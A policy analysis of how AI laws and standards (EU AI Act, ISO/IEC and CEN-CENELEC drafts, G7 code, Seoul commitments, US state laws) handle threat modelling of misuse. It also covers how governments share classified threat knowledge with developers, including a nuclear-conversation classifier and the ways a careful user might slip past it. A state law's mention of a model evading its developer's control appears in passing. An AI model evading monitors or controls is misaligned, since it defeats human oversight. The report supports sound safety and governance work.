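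The broader reading relies on the Act's definition, which requires behaviour to be foreseeable but doesn't mention whether it is lawful. The EU adopted the Act three years after the working group's document and could have added "lawful". Fraud is also among the most predictable uses of a bank's emails. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Management System* interprets Article 9 as requiring a risk assessment for use outside the intended purpose, "for example by a malicious actor".

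CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on AI risk management notes that foreseeable misuse can be intentional or unintentional, which seems to help this side, but the note doesn't settle whether the seller has to consider the fraudster. The 2021 document contains almost the same words and still excludes anyone who intends to break the law. The two statements are compatible because misuse can be intentional without being criminal, as when a student gets the bank's free chatbot to write his history essay.

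The broader reading is more convincing. The 2021 document isn't mandatory, and committees can adopt a different understanding for their own field. It also makes an exception for security, so it doesn't always let manufacturers ignore criminals. For a chatbot open to anyone, excluding unlawful use would leave out some of the most likely ways the product could hurt people.

Even so, the law doesn't oblige a provider to foresee everything a determined attacker might do. The seller should expect someone to type a stranger's address into the email field. It is much less clear that the seller should foresee a trick that takes a skilled attacker three months to discover. Guide 51 relies on the collective experience of users, and the 2021 document relies on past use and accident information. Such evidence is good for identifying familiar frauds but poor for identifying new attacks, which a misuse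 threat model also has to consider.

White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) lists "reasonably foreseeable misuse" among the concepts that the Act leaves undefined or defines unclearly. The courts are unlikely to clarify the phrase soon, because Article 9 doesn't apply to the chatbot until December 2027.

### The ISO/IEC standards: a duty to consider misuse, but little method

Three international standards on AI deal with risk or impact. ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, is non-binding guidance that adapts the general risk management standard ISO 31000 to AI. ISO 31000 defines risk in terms of an organisation's objectives, so the chatbot's seller might count only its own losses, as it might with SP 800-30. ISO/IEC 23894 lists security among the possible objectives, but this mainly concerns attacks on the AI system, and the standard has no separate procedure for analysing a person who uses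 the system to attack someone else.

ISO/IEC 42001, also from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks a company uses to govern its AI. A company can get a certificate for following it. The company has to assess what the intended use and foreseeable misuse of its AI systems could do to individuals and society. This requirement covers outsiders such as the stranger. But an auditor mostly checks that the company has a process and follows it, which doesn't prove that anyone thought of the email function.

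ISO/IEC 42005, from 2025, gives guidance on carrying out these impact assessments, including how to document intended and unintended uses, the people affected, and the harm that could come from failures and foreseeable misuse. It is the most helpful of the three for the chatbot, because listing the people affected might lead the seller to think of people who aren't customers. Unlike NIST's threat profile, it doesn't cover an attacker's resources or the chain of tasks. The event-based approach in ISO/IEC 27005 comes closer, but that standard is about information security.

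*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) mentions ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001 among the standards that list risk sources or measures relevant to general-purpose AI. These lists help a company remember a subject, but the company still has to do the analysis.

If the seller were only required to consider misuse, it might write, "Users may try to commit fraud. The chatbot refuses such requests." With a method to follow, the seller would go through the fraudster's tasks. He has to write the message, get it to the victim in the bank's name, talk her into revealing the password, and move the money. Any free chatbot can write the message. This product gives him something he can't easily get elsewhere only in the second task, reaching the victim in the bank's name, so the seller should put its effort there. A test of how often the chatbot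 refuses to write scams would have missed that risk.

### The European drafts on risk and cybersecurity

CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the AI Act at the Commission's request. The most relevant is the draft *AI Risk Management* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), known as prEN 18228. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout an AI system's life, and excludes risks to organisations themselves. This corrects the main problem with ISO/IEC 23894, because harm to third parties counts even if the company selling the system loses nothing.

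Under the draft's method, the provider traces a hazard through a risk scenario and a hazardous situation to the harm. For the chatbot, the hazard might be an email function that accepts any address, and the hazardous situation might be a stranger trusting an email faked to look like it came from her bank. This is close to a harm pathway, and an annex gives examples. But the clause on reasonably foreseeable misuse takes up less than one of the draft's roughly 70 pages. The definition also refers to the behaviour of all types of "relevant users", and a provider could argue that a fraudster isn't one. Like Article 9, the draft requires criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't set a level.

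The draft also defines "state of the art" as generally accepted good practice, which doesn't necessarily include the latest research. The EU Code of Practice uses the same phrase for work that goes beyond best practice. A seller could therefore meet the standard with a method that a signatory of the Code would have to improve on.

The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, does address malicious actors (CEN-CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026). It has clauses on identifying threats, testing, and what testers should assume an attacker knows. The attacks it covers include corrupting the training data, feeding the system deceptive inputs, and extracting confidential information. But the standard is meant to protect the AI system from unauthorised third parties who try to change how it works, and it leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards.

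This draft would probably apply if the fraudster had to trick the chatbot into ignoring the bank's rules, but probably not if the chatbot wrote the message on request and the email function worked as designed. Coverage would then depend on the risk management standard, prEN 18228, and it is uncertain whether a criminal's behaviour counts as foreseeable under it. CEN-CENELEC could close this gap by adding one sentence to that standard stating that foreseeable misuse includes unlawful use.

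| European standard | Subject | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft of May 2026; German public enquiry ended on 11 November |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of AI systems | Draft of May 2026; German public enquiry ended on 15 July |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Approved in June, with publication scheduled for August |

The German dates come from two documents by DIN, Germany's standards body: *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *Artificial intelligence* (2026). In June, iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) still listed EN 18286 as not harmonised. A finished European standard creates a legal presumption of compliance only after the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

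There may be little time to improve the drafts. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up work on AI standards by skipping the final formal vote on those that get a positive result at the enquiry stage. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry will then go into the next version. If this happens to prEN 18228, a comment asking for clearer treatment of criminals would not affect the first edition.

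### What the delay changes

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, including Article 9, from their original start date of August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. COBALT explains that the standards, the bodies that check compliance and the Commission's guidelines weren't ready.

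The chatbot's seller therefore has about another year to prepare. The delay helps if CEN-CENELEC finishes the standards in time, because the seller can follow a common procedure instead of guessing what Article 9 means. In the meantime, Article 9 does not require the seller to fix the email function, though other laws and the banks' contracts might.

The amendments that delayed these duties also dealt with two kinds of intentional misuse directly. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, reports that from 2 December 2026 the Act will prohibit AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or material depicting child sexual abuse. These prohibitions don't require anyone to decide whether the user's behaviour was foreseeable. Naming the harm works for outputs that are always unacceptable, but it wouldn't work for the fraudster's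 email, because a bank sometimes has to tell a customer that her account is locked.

### Why general-purpose models fit badly

All these standards depend on an intended purpose. The chatbot has a narrow one, so its seller can list the likely departures from it and block most of them. But the chatbot may run on a general-purpose language model from another company. The Act defines such a model partly by its ability to do many different tasks and work in many different products. Because the same message about a locked account can be correct in one product and a crime in another, the model's developer can say much less about what counts as a departure.

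The developer can still ban fraud in its terms of use, which puts fraud outside the intended purpose but doesn't show how anyone would commit it. The developer may not know that the chatbot can send emails. But it might notice the same telephone number in conversations at several banks, a pattern no single bank could see. Separate risk assessments for each product would miss that pattern.

General-purpose systems can also make it unclear who has the legal duties. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* considers a company where someone uses Microsoft's Copilot to screen job applications although Microsoft forbids it. Because this changes the system's purpose to a high-risk one, the company could become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. That rule makes sense for employers but does nothing about fraudsters, because they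 won't set up a risk management system.

The Act mostly deals with general-purpose models separately. Those with systemic risk have their own duties, and their developers can rely on the Code of Practice until a harmonised standard exists. No European standard on the misuse of general-purpose models appears to be under development. The nearest is the baseline security standard drafted in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), but it is about attacks on AI.

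Gipiškis and colleagues have written a catalogue of risks and safeguards for general-purpose AI that standards writers can freely copy word for word. One experimental safeguard is to train a model so that retraining it for malicious purposes becomes too expensive. They describe each safeguard but deliberately don't advise when to use it, and they warn that the catalogue isn't exhaustive. Standards writers would still have to add a procedure for working out which attackers a particular model would help.

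## What risks must developers identify under the G7 code, the Seoul commitments and US state laws?

Governments also address general-purpose models directly, in two sets of voluntary international commitments and in laws from three US states. These texts either name the outcomes developers should worry about or tell developers to decide which outcomes those are. None requires developers to specify who would cause an outcome or by what steps.

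### The G7's list of risks

The G7 published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* in October 2023. The code, available on the website of Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists eleven voluntary actions, and the first two deal with misuse.

Under Action 1, developers identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life. They should test the system at several points, especially before release, use outside testers as well as their own, and document what they do. The risks can be "accidental or intentional". When developers design the tests, they "commit to devote attention" to seven kinds of risk "as appropriate":

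- CBRN weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws;
- risks to health and safety, including interference with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harm to individuals and society, such as discrimination or breaches of privacy law;
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation;
- a chain reaction that could affect a whole city, field of activity or community.

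Only the weapons entry mentions an attacker. It covers ways that AI could lower barriers for "non-state actors", among others, whereas the order's example referred to "non-experts". Some non-state actors are experts. A sect with trained chemists, for example, would need help with different tasks than a lone beginner would.

The chain-reaction entry is the most unusual because it concerns how harm spreads. It would cover the ransomware gang that locks the computer systems of several neighbouring hospitals, so that none can take the others' ambulances. But the entry doesn't specify what causes the harm, so developers have to combine it with another risk on the list, in this case cyberattacks, before they can test anything.

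Under Action 2, developers should monitor for misuse after release and encourage outsiders to report problems, for example by offering prizes. Records of real misuse are some of the best evidence for a threat model, which is why NIST tells developers to study how people misused earlier models. The G7 doesn't explicitly ask developers to use such records to revise their list of risks, although it does ask them to update their risk management policies regularly under Action 5.

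The code also says that organisations should not develop or deploy AI in ways that "facilitate terrorism" or "promote criminal misuse". Read literally, this could rule out almost any good chatbot, since one that writes convincing business emails can also help phishers. The rule is workable only if developers decide how much help is too much, and the code gives no guidance on that.

### What companies report under the code

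The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, collects companies' accounts of how they follow the code. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* started in February 2025, and the first round produced 25 reports. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* explains that organisations answer a seven-part questionnaire, with one part on identifying and evaluating risks. The answers are public. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that the OECD lists the participants but does not endorse or certify them.

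In *How are AI developers managing risks?*, the OECD (2025) analysed reports from companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It found that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks, including adversarial testing and AI-based tools. Large technology firms tended to be ahead, particularly in assessing risks to society as a whole. The OECD's *G7 HAIP report insights for AI governance and risk management* summarises the findings from 20 organisations and adds that their approaches to identifying risks varied as much as the risks that concerned them.

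UDLAP, a Mexican university, is more critical of the same round. It says most reports described risk management in general terms with few figures, and some organisations marked questions as not applicable. Some wrote about a particular model and others about company-wide practice, which makes the reports hard to compare. This account is brief and secondary, but it is consistent with the questionnaire's design. The questionnaire asks organisations about their practices, so a company can truthfully answer that it uses red teams to look for CBRN and cyber risks without naming any attackers it considered.

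The OECD designed Version 2.0 of the questionnaire to bring in a wider range of organisations. That may make the answers even less useful for threat modelling, since most of the new respondents probably won't build models that could help anyone make a weapon.

### Why the Seoul thresholds need a threat model

The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 made a more specific promise to decide in advance how much risk is too much. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI policy documents, lists the first 16 signatories, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.

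Each company promised to publish a safety framework on "severe risks" before the next summit, in France. The companies also promised to:

- assess risks across the life cycle, including before release and, as appropriate, before and during training, taking account of "foreseeable use and misuse";
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they adequately reduced it, and monitor how close a model is to them;
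- explain how they chose the thresholds, with specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk;
- refrain from developing or deploying a model at all if they can't keep its risks below the thresholds.

The Seoul commitments don't name any severe risks. But 27 countries at the summit agreed to work together on shared thresholds, including for AI help with building biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

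A company can't choose a sensible threshold without a threat model. Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most one chance in 1,000 per year of a biological attack that kills many people. If 20 groups attempt such an attack each year, the model can raise each group's chance of success by about one in 20,000. If 200 groups attempt it, the limit is about one in 200,000. The company then has to work out which laboratory tasks these groups usually fail at, and how good a model's advice would have to be to make that much difference, before it can turn the limit into a score on a biology test.

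If the company publishes only the score, a reader can't tell whether it did all this or picked a round number. The Seoul commitments let companies define thresholds by capability, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model. Capability thresholds are the easiest to test, but they leave the assumptions about attackers unstated. Risk thresholds make these assumptions explicit, but they depend on uncertain figures, such as the number of attacker groups.

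The promise to give specific examples of intolerable situations comes closest to requiring a threat model. A careful company could give a complete threat profile. But "a terrorist uses the model to make a nerve agent" would also qualify, and testers could not learn from it what skills the terrorist had or at which step the model helped.

Later assessments suggest that companies have kept these promises unevenly. xAI had kept its promise to set thresholds, but the Future of Life Institute found that they were not tied to any threat scenario, so it is hard to see how xAI could properly explain them. Meta had withheld the details of its scenarios. The commitments allow this if publishing them would increase risk, but the company should still share them with trusted bodies such as its home government.

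The clauses that let some companies weaken their protections when a competitor does are harder to reconcile with the Seoul commitments. The signatories promised not to release a model whose risk exceeds the threshold, and they made no exception for cases where a competitor has already released a similar model. A company could avoid the conflict by defining its threshold in terms of marginal risk from the start, or it could change its approach later if it publicly explains why.

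### What counts as a catastrophe in California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which is also the general threshold in Executive Order 14110. They place the heaviest duties on large developers, meaning those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. These are "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", and more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

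- it provides "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a CBRN weapon;
- with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

Under the statute, a risk is catastrophic only if it involves both a large enough harm and one of these three behaviours. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the casualties and damage alongside the behaviours, as if any one of the four were enough.

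The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) now contain the same definition almost word for word. New York's original bill instead aimed to prevent "critical harm", which TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* describes as an event that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in property damage. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the harm also had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature, and the amendments of March 2026 brought it into line with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains.

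The new wording works better for rare disasters, because an attack with a 1% chance of happening can be a foreseeable and material risk even though it isn't a probable consequence. None of the three laws requires developers to quantify the likelihood.

The definition has a large gap for deliberate misuse. In the earlier hospital example, the ransomware gang's expert stepped in whenever the model failed, which let her attack twice as many hospitals. Her involvement is presumably "meaningful human oversight", so the cyberattack would fall outside the definition however much damage it did. If the gang started an AI agent and left it to work alone, the attack might be covered. The legislators were apparently thinking of models that act by themselves, but a criminal who supervises a model closely can be just as dangerous.

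The harm must also come from a single incident. The hospital scenario in the discussion of the EU's Code involved attacks on 25 hospitals and €200–600 million in damage. Even if the model acted alone and a court treated all 25 attacks as one incident, the risk would count as catastrophic only if more than 50 people died or were seriously injured. A series of smaller crimes would never qualify. If 10,000 phishing thefts cost $200,000 each, victims lose $2 billion, but each theft is far below the damage limit.

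"Expert-level assistance" is also ambiguous, because it could describe either the quality of the model's answers or what those answers enable a person to do. A lone beginner who is stuck on a routine laboratory step may need only advice that a good student could give. A developer that takes the phrase to mean only the quality of the answers could leave out the less sophisticated actors that NIST considers most important for chemical and biological threats.

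The definition largely avoids the problem of a moving baseline in NIST's draft. It excludes information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form, but only if that information comes from a source "other than a foundation model". So a developer can't excuse its model's answers on the grounds that a competitor's model gives the same ones. The baseline could still shift, because once someone posts a model's answer on a website, a developer might argue that the website is a separate source.

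### Frameworks, audits and penalties

A large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. The subject closest to threat modelling is how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. As under the Seoul commitments, the developer chooses the thresholds, and the state laws don't require it to say which attacker or chain of tasks they represent. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while the California and Illinois laws omit "in detail".

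A large developer also publishes summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. It can remove information for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or public safety, but has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit. It could probably remove details of a biological threat model.

The table shows the main differences between the laws. The Illinois signing date comes from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and the Illinois penalties come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

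| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Normal deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
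| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

A developer can also incur a penalty for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to be vague. If it writes that it will test every new model in a simulated hospital network with beginners, it has to do so, whereas it would be very hard to prove that it had violated a statement that it "considers relevant cyber threats". The ban on materially false or misleading statements offsets this incentive only when a company claims to have done more than it has. The penalties are also small. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas the EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

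Of the three states, only Illinois requires audits. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an early version of California's bill required annual audits starting in 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law dropped this requirement. New York's amended act doesn't require audits either, although Capitol News Illinois reported that the state requires one when a developer first becomes large enough.

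The Illinois auditor must be financially independent of the developer, have access to experts in the safety of advanced models, and see unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer then publishes the auditor's report, with redactions, within 30 days. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, not whether its threat model is sound. Suppose the framework requires stronger safeguards once a model scores 60% on a biology test. If the auditor confirms that the new model scored 55% and that the developer followed its own rules, the developer passes, even if a model scoring 40% could already help a lone actor past the hardest step.

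### The texts compared

| | G7 code | Seoul commitments | Three state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms named | Seven broad kinds of risk | None; "severe risks" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through one of three behaviours |
| Actors named | Non-state actors, for weapons only | None | None |
| Pathway required | No | No, but examples of intolerable situations | No |
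| Likelihood required | No | No, though a company may define thresholds by estimated risk | No figure; the risk must be "foreseeable and material" |
| Publication required | Reports on significant new releases | Safety framework, with exceptions | Framework and summaries of risk assessments; also audit reports in Illinois |
| Sanction | None | None | Penalties of up to $1 million or $3 million |

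A developer could use much the same paragraph to cover biological weapons under all of these texts. The developer would state that expert-level help with such a weapon is intolerable, give the test score that indicates such help, say that it chose the score after consulting specialists, and describe the safeguards that apply above that score. All of this could be accurate and still leave out the attacker, the tasks and the chance of success.

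Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have effectively set a national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all of them. If so, the gap for supervised cyberattacks is national too, and California's review of its law may not close it. The state's Department of Technology has to recommend updates each year to the law's definitions of covered models and developers, but not to its definition of catastrophic risk. In New York and Illinois, officials can recommend changes to any part of the law, but their first reports are not due until 2028 and 2029.

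New York could act sooner on threat models. The office within the Department of Financial Services that will administer its law can adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements to improve safety and transparency. It could ask large developers for the actor, the chain of tasks and the evidence behind each threshold, and let them submit the sensitive parts confidentially. Developers might argue that such a rule goes beyond what the legislature intended, since the governor had complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", but a rule asking for these three items would be specific.

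## How do governments share classified threat knowledge with developers?

Even when a developer submits its threat model to a regulator in confidence, it can include only what it knows. It can test its own AI model, but it knows little about who is trying to make a weapon, how far they have got, or why attempts have failed. Intelligence agencies and the police know more about such people, and government weapons laboratories know which technical details matter, but much of this knowledge is secret.

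The missing facts can change a risk estimate a great deal. Under the company's limit on biological attacks in the earlier example, the model could raise each group's chance of success by ten times as much if 20 groups were trying instead of 200. The company has to guess the number of groups, while an intelligence service may have an estimate.

### How NIST divides the work

In Appendix D of its draft, which covers chemical and biological misuse, NIST asks developers to assess what the model can do and which barriers it might lower. Government agencies, including state and local ones and the police, know more about attackers, past incidents and emerging scenarios. NIST suggests that federal agencies give developers "appropriate threat profiles" for their tests, so that developers don't have to invent the attackers. For the most important scenarios, agencies may also be able to explain what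 makes attempts succeed or fail.

This is a sensible division, but NIST doesn't name an agency to write the profiles or explain how a developer could get one. It also doesn't say how public and private risk assessments could work together. No agency appears to have published such a profile, though some may have supplied them privately.

NIST also gives examples of what developers might publish from their own assessments and what they might share only with a limited group. Developers decide case by case and can consult the government about sensitive findings.

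| Possibly useful to publish | Possibly better for a limited group |
|---|---|
| The general framework for writing scenarios or profiles | Detailed scenarios or profiles |
| Broad categories of attacker | Risk estimates for specific scenarios |
| The dimensions for assessing attackers, such as expertise | New routes to harm that the assessment revealed |
| The factors for ranking scenarios | Details of how someone could acquire an agent |
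| The general approach to quantifying risk | The specific steps of an attack |
| How the developer found and organised its experts | Information about specific pathogens |

NIST is probably too cautious about risk estimates. A rating of "low" for a broadly described scenario would help an attacker very little, and it would let outside experts dispute the estimate.

### Four channels

There are at least four ways for a government to use secret knowledge to improve a developer's work.

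| Channel | What the government gives | What the developer gives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company staff with security clearances | Secret briefings | Technical knowledge of the model | Cleared staff can't explain the secrets to their colleagues |
| Test questions written by government | The questions, or only the scores | Answers from the model | A developer that sees the questions could train the model on them |
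| Tests run by government | A result, sometimes with advice | The model, often with weaker safeguards | The developer may not learn the reason for the result |
| Jointly built detection tools | Warning signs of misuse | The tool and its test results | The tool may miss misuse that shows none of those signs |

Staff with security clearances can learn the most. Suppose one hears in a briefing that a violent group has already completed the task her company considers the main obstacle. She can ask her colleagues to test the tasks that come after it, but she can't tell them why, and they may decide to spend the money on something else. Companies and agencies publish very little about such briefings. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic spent over a year working with the government's nuclear experts on safe ways to use Claude in top secret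 environments. That work presumably needed cleared people on both sides, but it was about deploying the model rather than sharing a threat model.

The government has to decide whether to give developers its test questions. Sharing them shows developers what worries the experts, but anyone who steals the list can see this too. In July 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, NIST launched a testing programme that uses sequestered data, which it withholds from the people whose models it tests. The programme doesn't seem to be specifically about misuse, but the same method would work for misuse tests.

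Government-run tests protect classified material best because it never has to leave government facilities. They also require the most trust from the developer, which may have to hand over an unreleased model.

### Which US agency tests what

President Biden tried to organise the government's side of this in a National Security Memorandum on 24 October 2024 (White House, 2024). He made the US AI Safety Institute at NIST the developers' main contact and divided the testing, which was voluntary for developers, among several agencies. NIST cites the memorandum as one of its reasons for writing AI 800-1.

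| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | US AI Safety Institute | National Security Agency (NSA), ready within 120 days |
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department, mainly through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | Same, ready within 120 days |
| Chemical and biological | US AI Safety Institute | A plan within 210 days from the Energy Department, DHS and the institute; an Energy Department pilot project within 270 days |
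| Models acting autonomously | US AI Safety Institute | None assigned |

The instructions for nuclear testing were the most detailed. The NNSA, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, was to develop automated tests and a way for experts to question models by hand, using classified threat information where relevant. It was to complete an initial evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model at the right level of classification. Where appropriate, it was also to test a version modified to perform better.

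For chemical and biological threats, the agencies first had to work out how to run classified tests. One difficulty was making sure nobody mistook the tests for work on offensive weapons. A government laboratory that checks whether a model can help make a weapon may have to do some of the same work as a weapons programme.

Agencies had to share their results with the AI Safety Institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. If an agency concluded that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute would pass the finding to the developer, along with any recommendations for reducing the risk. The memorandum didn't guarantee the developer an explanation of the threat behind the finding.

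The shortest of these testing deadlines passed in February 2025, a month after President Trump took office, and it is unclear how many the agencies met. Some of the arrangements have continued, including the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* describes TRAINS as a group of experts from several agencies, convened by the institute's successor, CAISI. Evaluators from across government can take part in CAISI's tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. This gives a small testing centre access to expertise it could not hire itself. NIST doesn't explain how much of the feedback reaches the developer.

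### CAISI's agreements with developers

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements with the US institute in August 2024. In May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said the earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to match the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements cover tests before and after release, joint research and classified testing. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

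NIST says developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. As with the UK institute's Zero Energy tests, the results apply to an attacker who has got round the safeguards, so a worrying result doesn't necessarily mean the released model is dangerous. The developer still has to show that its safeguards would stop the attacker in question.

NIST took the announcement down the following week. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* cites a Washington Post report that the agency did so because of sensitivities within the White House.

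In August the administration finalised its own voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). More than a month later the White House had still not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, but they apply much less to the rules for who gets tested and when.

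### How did the NNSA help Anthropic detect dangerous nuclear questions?

The best-documented case of sharing concerns nuclear weapons, where the law is especially strict. The Atomic Energy Act can restrict even work based entirely on public sources. CITP Blog's *AI “Born Secret”?*, from a Princeton research centre, describes how a student, John Aristotle Phillips, designed a weapon on paper from public information in 1976. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. A company that writes its own detailed nuclear tests might therefore create material it isn't allowed to share.

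Anthropic began working with the NNSA in April 2024. The two organisations went through these steps:

1. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers from Claude models in a secure environment.
2. The NNSA wrote a list of signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a level of classification that allowed Anthropic to see it.
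3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations as worrying or harmless.
4. Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial prompts, using examples from the NNSA, and ran the classifier on them.
5. The NNSA checked whether the labels were right, and Anthropic improved the classifier and repeated the process.

Using artificial prompts meant Anthropic didn't have to show the government its users' conversations and the NNSA didn't have to reveal classified information.

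The classifier caught 94.8% of the worrying prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. It therefore missed 5.2% of the worrying prompts, and these misses made up 3.8% of all labels, so about 73% of the test prompts were worrying (3.8/5.2 = 0.73). FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300, so only about 80 were harmless. By a standard calculation, with zero errors in 80 attempts, the true error rate on harmless prompts could still be almost 4%.

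Even a much lower rate of false alarms would matter in real use, where nearly all conversations are harmless. Suppose that ten conversations in a million are dangerous and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would catch nine or ten of the dangerous ones, but also produce about 10,000 false alarms.

Anthropic got false alarms when it tried the classifier on a share of real conversations. Events in the Middle East had led many people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their questions. A further step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but the testers' prompts were deliberately worrying, so the result doesn't show that the classifier would catch a careful spy, who would try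 to sound like a student.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, calls Anthropic's promise "security theater". She argues that a model's abilities are limited by its training data, so the classifier serves no purpose if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

The objection is too strong, because Phillips needed no secrets for his design, though building a weapon takes much more than a design on paper. A classifier can also reveal that someone is looking for help, even if the model's answers are useless. But Khlaaf is right that the public can't tell how much danger the classifier prevents. Anthropic's account of the project doesn't include what the NNSA found in its year of testing, and those findings may well be classified.

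### The UK's single intermediary

In the UK, the AI Security Institute acts as an intermediary between the security services and developers. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Laboratory for AI Security Research and what it calls the national security community. It uses these partners' insight into existing threats to decide what to test.

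The institute mostly shares conclusions with developers. It reports worrying capabilities and weaknesses in safeguards, recommends ways to reduce specific risks, and points out gaps in a model's refusal training. It shares its evaluations and risk models more widely within government, partly to help the police set priorities. It also wants to study real criminal prompts with developers and the police. Developers can see what criminals type into their models, so this would give the government evidence it usually lacks.

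American politics can interrupt this channel. The Trump administration had asked companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK institute new models before release, but reversed that decision by October, according to a Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). While the request stood, the institute risked being unable to warn anyone about a model until it was public.

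### What are the costs?

The most obvious drawback of a secret threat model is that outsiders can't check it. If an agency overestimates one group and overlooks another, every developer that relies on it will make the same mistake. The usual reason for secrecy, which the UK institute gives, is that publication could help attackers or let developers prepare for the tests. That justifies withholding the details, but an agency could still publish its methods, its broad categories of attacker and how it chose its experts. All three are on NIST's list of things that may be useful to publish.

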